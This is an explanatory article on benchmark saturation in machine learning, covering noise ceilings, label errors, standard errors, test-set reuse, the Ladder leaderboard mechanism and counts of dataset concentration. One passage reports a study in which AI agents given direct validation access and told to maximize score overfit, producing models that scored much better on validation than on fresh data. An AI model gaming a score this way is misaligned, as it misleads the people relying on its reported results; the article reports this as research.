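# Benchmark saturation and narrow task coverage in machine-learning evaluation

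## What benchmarks are and what it means for one to be saturated

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset, a task and a scoring rule that researchers share in order to compare models. The task is the kind of problem posed, such as naming the object in a picture. The dataset comes in two parts. Developers fit a model to the training set, where every example carries its answer, and then run the finished model on the test set, which stays out of training. The scoring rule turns the model's answers into a number. Usually that number is accuracy:

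accuracy = test examples where the model's answer matches the label ÷ all test examples

The label is the recorded answer, usually supplied by a person. A model's answer is scored as correct only if it matches the label, even when the label is wrong. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, and the best score reported so far is called the state of the art.

The arrangement grew out of distrust of speech-recognition research. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) traces one account of its origin to a letter by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, who accused speech-recognition engineers of "glamor" and "deceit" and discouraged further funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in the late 1980s DARPA, the US defense research agency, began to judge the work it funded on concrete prediction problems, with public training data and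 unseen test data. One early product was TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences for speech recognition. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan), researchers in the DARPA speech program at first objected to two tests a year, but later began testing themselves every hour.

Researchers have kept using shared benchmarks for practical reasons. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that a well-funded institution can pay once for collecting and labeling the data, after which anyone can take part. A single agreed measure also lets a whole field see whether a new method is better without waiting for peer review or a theoretical argument. Teams need to use the same test set because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note, if each gathered its own test pictures, even by an identical procedure, the sets would differ enough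 in difficulty to hide the differences between models.

### MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet and GLUE

MNIST dates from 1998. Each item is a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image of one handwritten digit, which the model has to name. There are 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Datasets* reproduces a leaderboard from February 1999, on which a simple linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong and the best method got 0.7% wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, or about 13 errors on the 10,000 test images.

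CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of color photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto, and Ultralytics' *CIFAR-10 Dataset* gives a 2009 technical report as its source. In CIFAR-10, a model might have to assign a blurry thumbnail of a frog to one of ten categories. CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer categories and is harder. Each set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report CIFAR-10 results. *MaskAnyNet* (2025), a paper on a training method, reports a score of 99.41% on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-100 scores are roughly 96 to 97%, according to two score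 trackers, CodeSOTA's *CIFAR-100* (2026) and Wizwand's *Image Classification*, whose entries are not all verified.

ImageNet is much bigger, with over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the part used in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The competition counted an answer as correct if the label was among a model's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error under this rule fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained person. Papers now mostly report top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess, on 50,000 validation images that serve as the test set. The best model tested in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) scored 91.33%, leaving out images that show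 none of the 1,000 categories. One of the paper's example images is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a cell phone and a desk. A model that answers "computer keyboard" gets no credit under the original label.

GLUE, from 2018, is a set of nine English-language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favorable. In the task called RTE, the model must decide whether one piece of text follows from another. One item pairs a report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer with the statement that Christopher Reeve had an accident. Christopher Reeve did have an accident, but the report does not establish it, so the right answer is no. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists test sets ranging from 146 to 391,000 items, yet the overall score is a plain average over tasks. One answer in the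 smallest task therefore changes the total by about 0.08 points, far more than one answer in the largest.

By July 2019, the top score on GLUE was already 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder successor that many of GLUE's creators had built by then. Systems passed the human estimate on that benchmark too. The best score was 91.3 in 2022, when active competition ended, according to CodeSOTA.

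### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. People often call a benchmark saturated once models beat humans on it, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues reject that usage because two models can both beat humans and still differ clearly from each other.

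Two hypothetical leaderboards illustrate the difference. Each uses a 1,000-question test whose answer key has ten errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 99%.

| Rank | Leaderboard A | Leaderboard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 39.5% |

A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar questions. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On leaderboard A, first and fifth place are 0.5 points apart, but the gap would have to be about 1.0 point to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. On leaderboard B, the gap is 2.3 points and would have to be about 4.3. Because the models answer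 the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect somewhat smaller gaps. Neither ranking is very reliable, but only a new test can fix this for A, whereas B may separate models again as soon as someone builds a better model.

The 99% in the example is the noise ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get when some labels are wrong and the grading is faulty. Nobody knows the exact ceiling on real benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues, who also build a numerical index of saturation, use the best observed score as a stand-in. The ceiling can be well below 100%. Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators recheck all the ImageNet validation images. Of the 48,114 images that show at least one of the 1,000 categories, the annotators upheld the original label on 43,964, or 91.4%. A model that always named something really in the picture could score no higher than that.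 The best model already scores 91.33%, so it could gain almost none of the remaining nine points by answering correctly.

That model is not faultless, either. It misses about 3% of the images whose labels are sound, and it makes up the loss by agreeing with labels that the annotators rejected, presumably because the training labels have similar faults. CIFAR-10 has the same oddity on a smaller scale. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts 0.8% of its test labels as wrong because most people who looked at the image chose another class, so a model scoring 99.41% must agree with the outvoted label on at least twenty or so images. (People can misread a blurry thumbnail too, so some of those labels may be right after all.)

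ImageNet is close to its ceiling. Whether it is fully saturated depends on which models are compared, because with 50,000 images even a 0.4-point gap between two models is larger than chance would explain. It is harder to know whether such a gap reflects better recognition or closer agreement with bad labels.

### Three ways for coverage to be narrow

The complaint that machine learning tests too narrowly can mean at least three things, and critics do not always separate them.

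Task coverage may be narrow across a whole field. Researchers working on a problem may all use the same few datasets even though many exist, and Koch and colleagues found that this concentration was growing in most areas they studied. Even if each paper were careful, the field would learn little about anything those datasets leave out.

A criticism of narrow task coverage may be about a single paper. Suppose researchers test a new language model only on film reviews and conclude that it understands sentiment, or even language. Their claim is broader than their test supports, regardless of how many datasets other people use. A more modest claim would fix the problem as well as a second test would.

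Coverage can also be narrow within a single dataset. TIMIT had recordings of 630 speakers. According to the table in *Datasets*, 578 of them were white and 26 were Black; about 70% were men, and most worked for Texas Instruments. A model could do very well on TIMIT without anyone learning how it handled other kinds of voices.

A paper with results on ten datasets looks broad, but if all ten consist of tidy photographs taken in daylight, none of them tests how a model handles cluttered or dark scenes. GLUE moved beyond single-task testing by including nine tasks, but all of them use short English texts.

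### Words for what goes wrong

A failure mode is a describable condition under which a model repeatedly goes wrong. Volkov and colleagues marked the ImageNet pictures in which the object is an imitation, such as a toy or a drawing, and all ten models they tested did worse on these. The score of one widely used classifier, EfficientNetV2, fell from 88.8% to 79.0%.

Finding this failure required a slice, a subset of test examples that share a property and get a separate score. The slice had only 410 of the 31,448 pictures with a single valid category, so closing the whole ten-point gap would raise the overall score by just 0.13 points, and nobody reading the leaderboard would notice the failure or its repair.

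A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the dataset but not in general. For example, a model may have to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. If the people who wrote the contradictory sentences tended to use the word "not", the model can score well by looking for "not" and ignoring the first sentence. Wang and colleagues checked for this in an extra set of diagnostic sentence pairs they had written for GLUE by testing classifiers that received only the second sentence. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, about what guessing among three answers would give, so that shortcut was absent.

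Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on. In the government collection from which MNIST was drawn, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups' digits, which removed the shift from the benchmark, but models can still encounter such shifts in use.

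Contamination is the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. For example, the web pages used to train a language model may include one that lists a benchmark's questions and answers. Hardt's essay compares this to cramming, where a weaker student may outscore a stronger one by preparing better for that exam.

### A claim that evidence could count against

The testable form of the worry is that high scores on a few saturated tests coexist with failures that broader or harder tests would show. GLUE is an early example. The *SuperGLUE* paper reports that in the summer of 2019, when the top overall GLUE score was above the human estimate, models reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic sentence pairs, on a correlation scale where people reached 0.80, and did no better than chance on some kinds of sentence. This is only one case, and an old one. The pairs were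 also picked by hand to be revealing, so they do not show how often such failures would occur in ordinary text.

The claim would be weaker if models near the ceiling of an old test rarely failed on wider ones, if researchers tested more broadly than critics suppose, or if most of the failures were bad labels. Hardt already gives one reason to doubt it, arguing that the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well from one image dataset to another, even though the accuracy figures do not. If that holds generally, old benchmarks are still useful for choosing between two models, but much less useful for estimating how often the chosen one will be wrong. The evidence comes from statistical theory, counts of what papers test on, score histories, rebuilt and relabeled test sets, altered and repeated questions, comparisons across tasks, records of deployed systems, and the tests that companies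 run before releasing a model.

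## What a near-perfect score can and cannot show

Part of the worry about saturated benchmarks is sampling error, which affects any model's score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test set's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of accuracy on that pool. A score of 99.5% on 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST test set, has a standard error of √(0.995 × 0.005/10,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so accuracy on the pool is probably between 99.36% and 99.64%. A score of 95% on 1,319 questions, the size of the grade-school math test GSM8K, has a standard error of about 0.6 points and an interval from 93.8% to 96.2%.

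### How small a gap a test can detect

| | 99.5% on 10,000 images | 95% on 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 66 |
| Standard error of the score | 0.07 points | 0.6 points |
| Smallest significant gap between two such models, comparing averages | 0.20 points (20 images) | 1.7 points (22 questions) |
| The same, comparing item by item, if the models share four-fifths of their errors | 0.09 points (9 images) | 0.8 points (10 questions) |

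The two tests are about equally precise when measured in items, though the image test looks far more precise. Near the ceiling, comparisons depend on the number of wrong answers, because items that every model gets right cannot show which model is better. The best MNIST methods make about 13 errors. If methods are compared only by their averages, a new one would have to make about four errors for the improvement to be significant.

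Comparing averages ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favor either one. Let *b* be the number of items that only the first model gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The first model's lead is statistically significant if *b* − *c* is more than about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*).

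*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) uses two classifiers, each two points ahead of a rival, to illustrate how the same lead can be strong or weak evidence. One does better than its rival on 2% of the items and the same on the rest, while the other does better on 30% and worse on 28%. On a 1,000-item test, the first classifier wins all 20 disagreements, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. The second wins 300 and loses 280, which would often happen by chance.

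*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) works through a more typical case, in which one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits and another makes 170. If we compare only the average error rates, the 0.3-point gap is too small to show that the first classifier is worse, since it would have to be about 0.37 points. But only the first classifier misclassifies 40 of the digits, and only the second misclassifies 10. The difference of 30 is more than four times √50, the standard deviation we would expect if the two were equally accurate. Yadav and Bottou write that, at best, four extra errors are enough to show that one classifier is worse. The number should be five, because four fair coins all come up heads one time in sixteen, which is more than 5%.

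The gaps in the table are the smallest *observed* gaps that count as significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, the test would miss it about half the time. The true gap has to be about 40% larger for the test to catch it four times out of five. Miller uses the same reasoning to plan tests. Under his assumptions about how much two models agree, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five.

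All of these figures assume the items are independent, but often they are not. MGSM, another math test, has the same 250 questions in each of ten languages. Miller found that treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one of Anthropic's models. Accounting for the translations raised it to 1.62, about what 700 independent questions would give. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Many papers report no standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating them.

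### How an average hides a condition

A precise average can still cover up very uneven performance. Suppose an image classifier fails on every night scene and is right about everything else. If 50 of the 10,000 test pictures (0.5%) are night scenes, it scores 99.5%. In a security camera where night scenes make up 20% of the pictures, its accuracy can be no higher than 80%:

0.20 × 0% + 0.80 × 100% = 80%

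A second classifier also scores 99.5%, but its 50 errors are spread evenly across all kinds of picture, so it would keep that accuracy in the camera. A larger test set with the same mix of pictures would not distinguish the two, because even a million pictures would only measure the same 99.5% more precisely. A classifier can score 99.5% and still fail on every picture taken under some condition, as long as that condition makes up no more than 0.5% of the test.

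MNIST has a milder version of this. Yadav and Bottou traced its test images to their writers and found that nearly half came from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose handwriting is so clean that it adds little to the total error. High school students wrote the rest. If a model's overall error is 1% and nearly all of it comes from the students' digits, its error on those digits is close to 2%.

Scoring the night scenes as a separate slice would expose the failure in the example, because a score of 0 out of 50 is unmistakable. Smaller differences are harder to detect. At 90% accuracy on 50 images, the standard error is 4.2 points, so two models would have to differ by about 12 points for a comparison of their averages to show the difference. Someone also has to think of the slice beforehand. A researcher who tries a hundred arbitrary slices should expect about five to look significantly bad by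 chance.

### What zero failures allow one to conclude

The standard-error formula gives zero for a perfect score, which wrongly implies that a model with 20 right answers out of 20 could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that works poorly on small tests and for scores near 0 or 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

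If a model's true failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent items without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that probability is below 5%, a clean run would be unlikely, so *p* is probably lower. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and this result is called the rule of three. Zero failures in 1,000 items means, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 0.3%, and zero in 10,000 means at most about 0.03%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million items would take about three million items without a failure.

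The limit on the failure rate holds only for data like the test data. Suppose the image classifier gets all 10,000 pictures right, including 50 night scenes. Its failure rate on that mix is at most 0.03%, but its failure rate on night scenes could still be about 6%, because the test has only 50 of them. If the test has no pictures of snow, it sets no limit on the failure rate for snow.

A near-perfect score is also weaker evidence when the test items are not independent. If a model correctly reads all 4,999 digits written by the 48 Census employees, its failure rate on those employees' handwriting is at most 0.06%. For estimating how well it reads other people's handwriting, the number of independent trials is closer to 48 than to 4,999. The model might be unable to read the handwriting of up to about 6% of writers, even writers of the same kind.

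### Why wrong labels matter most near the top

Wrong labels put the noise ceiling below 100%, and they can also reward worse models. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then

score = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on soundly labeled items + *e* × agreement with the wrong labels

Label errors can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 of them mislabeled. Model P misclassifies 60 of the 9,900 correctly labeled images and never matches a wrong label, so it scores 98.4%. Model Q misclassifies the same 60 images and 40 more, but it matches the wrong label on 70 of the mislabeled images, so it scores 98.7%, 0.3 points higher than P.

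A significance test cannot correct for bad labels, because it only establishes that Q agrees with the answer key more often. Q matches the key on 70 of the disagreements and P on 40. That lead is significant, and a bigger test set with the same kind of mistakes would make it more significant. A 1% share of bad labels can decide the ranking when models have 1% error rates, though it is a minor problem when they have 10% error rates.

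How much labeling mistakes matter depends on their kind. If annotators make mistakes at random, no model can learn to predict them, and they lower every model's score by about the same amount. The models' ranking should then stay the same, though with more noise. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a stronger result, that with unreliable annotators, collecting a single noisy label per item is optimal for comparing models. Presumably the effort saved on extra labels goes into more items. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, especially if annotators with the same habits also labeled the training data, as seems to have happened with ImageNet.

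### Why reusing a test set could wear it out

The formulas so far assume that the test set had no influence on the model. In practice, researchers see a score, change the model and try again, and they have done so on MNIST for more than 25 years.

Reusing a test set does limited damage if researchers choose all their models before seeing any scores. Testing more models makes it more likely that one scores well by chance, but the possible error grows slowly. For *k* models and *n* items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*). With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this cautious bound puts a single model's score within 1.4 points of its true accuracy, all scores for a thousand models within 2.3 points, and all scores for a million within 3.0. For large *k*, the bound grows roughly in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*).

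A high score on a hidden test set can be misleading when each submission may depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The hidden labels are yes or no. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that happen to score above 50%. The attacker then takes a majority vote of these lists for each item, which combines their slight advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the final vote should score about 57% on the hidden labels but only 50% on new data, where it is still guessing.

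In this worst case, the error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the submissions doubles it. Ignoring constants, the error after a thousand submissions to a 10,000-item test is √(log *k*/*n*) ≈ 2.6 points for models fixed in advance and √(*k*/*n*) ≈ 32 points for adaptive ones. Keeping the answers secret does not prevent this, because an attacker can gradually infer them from the scores.

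### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes less about each submission. The organizer keeps a record of the lowest error rate so far and calculates each new submission's error on the hidden labels. If the new error beats the record by more than a fixed step, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise, the participant sees the old record again. With a step of 0.5 percentage points and a record of 5.0%, a submission with a 4.8% error rate returns 5.0%, while one with 4.2% returns 4.0%.

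This works because an error rate that starts at 100% and falls by at least half a point each time can fall only about 200 times, however many submissions there are. Submitters learn only when those drops occurred and how large they were. That allows far fewer possible histories than exact scores would, so the argument for models fixed in advance can cover every model that could arise in any of them. In the random-guessing attack, hardly any list beats the record by half a point, so the attacker has little to combine.

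However, the Ladder's guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the accuracy of the best result so far. Its error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On a 10,000-item test, again without constants, that is about 12 points for a thousand submissions and 13 for a million. An error bar of 12 points is too wide to be useful, but a thousand times more submissions add only about one point. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the dependence on test size from 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 by adding randomness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when participants cheat by using several accounts, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

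The step is awkward to choose in practice, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It requires a submission to beat the record by one standard error of the item-by-item difference. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through this version, only a few places in the top ten changed. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, while the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

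### Why the worst case may be rare

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow it without meaning to. They roughly do so if they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore smaller differences in score.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, compared two kinds of feedback for AI agents doing machine-learning research. After each attempt, some agents saw the full score and others learned only whether they had beaten their best so far. On all eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the agents with less feedback did at least as well on data that neither group had seen, so they did not need the full score to make this progress. Agents did overfit when they were given direct access to the validation examples and told to maximize the score at all costs. Of the 102 successive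 best models they produced under those conditions, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data.

Similarity between models and the number of categories in a task may also limit overfitting to a reused test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing many such similar models gives fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) showed that overfitting is harder with more categories. Its best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, gained only about three points in 5,000 submissions and required tricks that nobody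 would stumble on by accident.

Item-by-item comparisons also stay reliable through more reuse of a test set than the scores themselves do. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The conclusion that the second is better would remain valid as one of up to 4,545 such comparisons. After only 50 experiments, though, the interval around the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from the second's. The calculation assumes that researchers list the comparisons in advance, which they don't, but it suggests that a heavily reused test set should remain useful for ranking models for some time after its accuracy figures have become unreliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little substantial overfitting.

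Two recent papers describe conditions, one of them automated search, in which that record may be a poor guide. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and judged every change on the same test set. Under some existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Under their own rule, the model learned only which change had won, if any, and accepting a change required stronger evidence as the rounds went on. All the changes accepted under this rule were real improvements, and the final classifier was within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

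The Ladder's protection also depends on there being a single record to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, consider leaderboards where users can weight the tasks as they like, so many different models can be "best". They prove that for a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for *k* submissions still grows only with log *k*. But if the number of tasks is on the order of log *k* (about 14 for a million submissions, times some constant), the test size needed grows with √*k*. The best possible method would need as much to score every submission accurately, so tracking only the best results no longer reduces the test size needed.

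Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of artificial submissions. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall average, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development resembles this attack. Still, adding tasks and reporting each one separately, the usual remedy for narrow testing, also gives developers more scores to fit.

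## Counting dataset use from large catalogues of papers

How fast a test set wears out depends partly on how many researchers work on it, and how narrowly a field tests depends on which other datasets they use. Scores alone don't show which papers use which datasets, so this has to be counted. Koch and colleagues did so for papers from 2015 to 2020 and describe their work as the first quantitative analysis of benchmarking across the whole field.

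Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website run by researchers at Facebook AI Research that linked machine-learning papers to datasets, code and scores. Anyone could add a task, or a result from a publicly available paper. Once someone had entered a dataset, the site's software searched other papers for its name to find further uses. Koch and colleagues downloaded the catalogue on June 16, 2021, and found 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that used them.

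They recorded two kinds of task for each use. The origin task is the one the dataset's creators had in mind, and the destination task is the one the later paper works on. For example, ImageNet's origin tasks are recognizing and locating objects. If a later paper uses ImageNet for image generation, that is the destination task.

The raw links needed a lot of cleaning:

- Koch and colleagues kept only datasets that someone other than the creators had used.
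- The site's software linked a paper to a dataset if the name came up several times, even if the paper only discussed it. They therefore dropped every link where the paper and the dataset had no task label in common.
- For 640 papers that introduced a dataset, the catalogue gave no task at all. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were in this group. Two members of the team assigned tasks by hand to the 90 most used and dropped the other 550, which accounted for 10.2% of all uses.
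- Tasks in the catalogue have subtasks, so counting both would count many uses twice. The team kept only parent tasks, and only the larger half of those, which left 133.

The analysis of concentration then covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers. The average of fewer than two uses per paper is a poor guide to how many datasets a typical paper tests on, because the cleaning may have removed real uses along with false ones.

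### What the Gini coefficient measures

To measure concentration within a task, Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has *n* datasets and researchers used dataset *i* a total of *xᵢ* times, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ÷ (2*n* × Σⱼ *xⱼ*)

Suppose a task has five datasets, with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 uses. The ten pairs of datasets differ by 40, 50, 55, 55, 10, 15, 15, 5, 5 and 0, which adds up to 250. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 500. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so G is 0.50.

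With only five datasets, though, G cannot exceed 0.80, even if one dataset has nearly all the uses. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by *n*/(*n* − 1), here 5/4, which gives 0.625. For comparison, they cite World Bank income-inequality figures of 0.246 for Slovenia, 0.414 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country on the list.

The coefficient measures how evenly researchers spread their work over the datasets they use. It does not measure how many datasets there are, as two more invented tasks make clear:

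| Uses of each dataset | Gini | Corrected Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The task with two datasets gets the best score even though its coverage is the narrowest. The Gini goes up in the last row even though researchers have tried five new datasets without giving up any old ones. The coefficient also doesn't show how broadly individual papers test. If five datasets have 20 uses each, the Gini is zero whether every paper tests on all five or each paper tests on only one.

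### Rising concentration

Koch and colleagues calculated a corrected Gini for each task in each year in which it had at least ten papers. By 2020, the median was 0.60. Comparing the raw medians over time could mislead, because the tasks also grew and larger tasks tend to be more concentrated. The team therefore fitted a beta regression, a type of model for outcomes between 0 and 1. It predicts the Gini from the year, the task's size and age, and whether the task belongs to computer vision, language or general methodology, with a separate starting level for each task. For a task of average size and age, the predicted Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

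The trend was weaker in language tasks. In the model, the ratio G/(1 − G) grows by an estimated factor of about 1.10 a year. For language tasks, this is multiplied by 0.92, which gives about 1.01, or practically no growth. This result is also the least stable, because the direction of the language trend varied with the form of the model, and the difference between language and other tasks was no longer significant when Koch and colleagues included all 269 parent tasks.

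The overall rise was more robust. It still appeared when the smaller tasks were included, except among the very smallest, and when the measure was switched to Pielou evenness, an entropy-based measure that equals 1 when all datasets get the same use. The median evenness was 0.69, so the invented task with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 uses, at 0.72, is close to a typical real task.

The level of concentration depends more on which tasks are sampled. With all years pooled, the median Gini coefficient was 0.72 for the 133 largest parent tasks and 0.65 for all 269. Including subtasks lowered it to 0.48, though Koch and colleagues discourage reading much into that figure because the coefficient is biased in small samples.

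They summarize the trend as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", which is slightly more than a rising Gini coefficient can establish. The Gini would also rise if researchers kept using the old datasets and a growing number of new ones found only a few users each. The figures on borrowing make this explanation plausible.

### Borrowed datasets and twelve institutions

For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated the share of papers that used datasets borrowed from other tasks, and the share of the distinct datasets in use that had been made for that task. The table gives the median of each share across the tasks in each category.

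| | All tasks | Computer vision | Methodology | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using borrowed datasets | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Datasets made for the task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Outside language research, researchers make plenty of datasets for their own tasks but mostly use datasets made for other tasks. Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers evaluating on datasets developed for that task. Borrowing is not necessarily a fault, since researchers sometimes add new labels to suit the new task, but the catalogue does not distinguish these datasets from those reused unchanged. There was too little data to say whether borrowing had increased.

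In a third analysis, over half of the 43,140 dataset uses were of datasets from twelve institutions, going by where the last author of each dataset's paper worked. Bernard Koch explains in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that these institutions mostly owe their position to one or two datasets each. The finding therefore largely reflects the popularity of a few datasets and adds little independent evidence of concentration. It still bears on who chooses the problems, since some kinds of data, such as self-driving car data, are held by only a few places.

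A more recent analysis of another catalogue also found concentration among the institutions that create language-model benchmarks. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) weighted 134 benchmarks by citations and GitHub stars, then divided the weight among the creators' institutions. The top three of 424 institutions held nearly half the weight, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.89. Concentration showed no statistically significant change over time. These figures measure attention to benchmarks, not their use in papers. They also rely on a language model to guess many of the affiliations from a paper's title and an author's name.

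### How much the catalogue missed

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used a July 2022 copy of Papers With Code mainly to study how scores level off, but they also counted the papers reporting results on each dataset. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language and 21% in vision had as many papers as all the others together. When they included datasets from every year, the top 10% in language and 5% in vision had as many as the rest. Age presumably explains part of that difference, since papers have had more time to accumulate for older datasets.

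They also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. The popular datasets served a median of two task types, compared with one for the unpopular ones, and were more often collections of several smaller benchmarks. About a third of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Forty datasets is a small sample, but the comparison does not support the idea that researchers favour the narrowest tests.

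All of this depends on how complete the catalogue was, which Ott and colleagues checked directly. They picked ten language and ten vision datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They then inspected a random 365 of those papers and found 14 with results that were records at the time. Scaling up gives

14/365 × 7,595 ≈ 291 papers with record results

The catalogue had record results from 95 papers, so it seems to have captured 95/291, or about a third.

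The estimate that the catalogue captured a third of the papers with record results is very uncertain. Ott and colleagues chose 365 papers to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which is reasonable for a share near 50%, but the share they found was 3.8% (14 papers). The exact 95% interval for that share is about 2.1% to 6.3%, or roughly 160 to 480 papers with record results, so the catalogue captured between 20% and 60% of them. This range excludes the uncertainty from which 20 datasets they picked. Their description is also ambiguous about whether the 14 papers include any whose results were already in the catalogue. If none were, the total would be about 291 + 95 = 386 papers, and the catalogue would have captured only a quarter of them.

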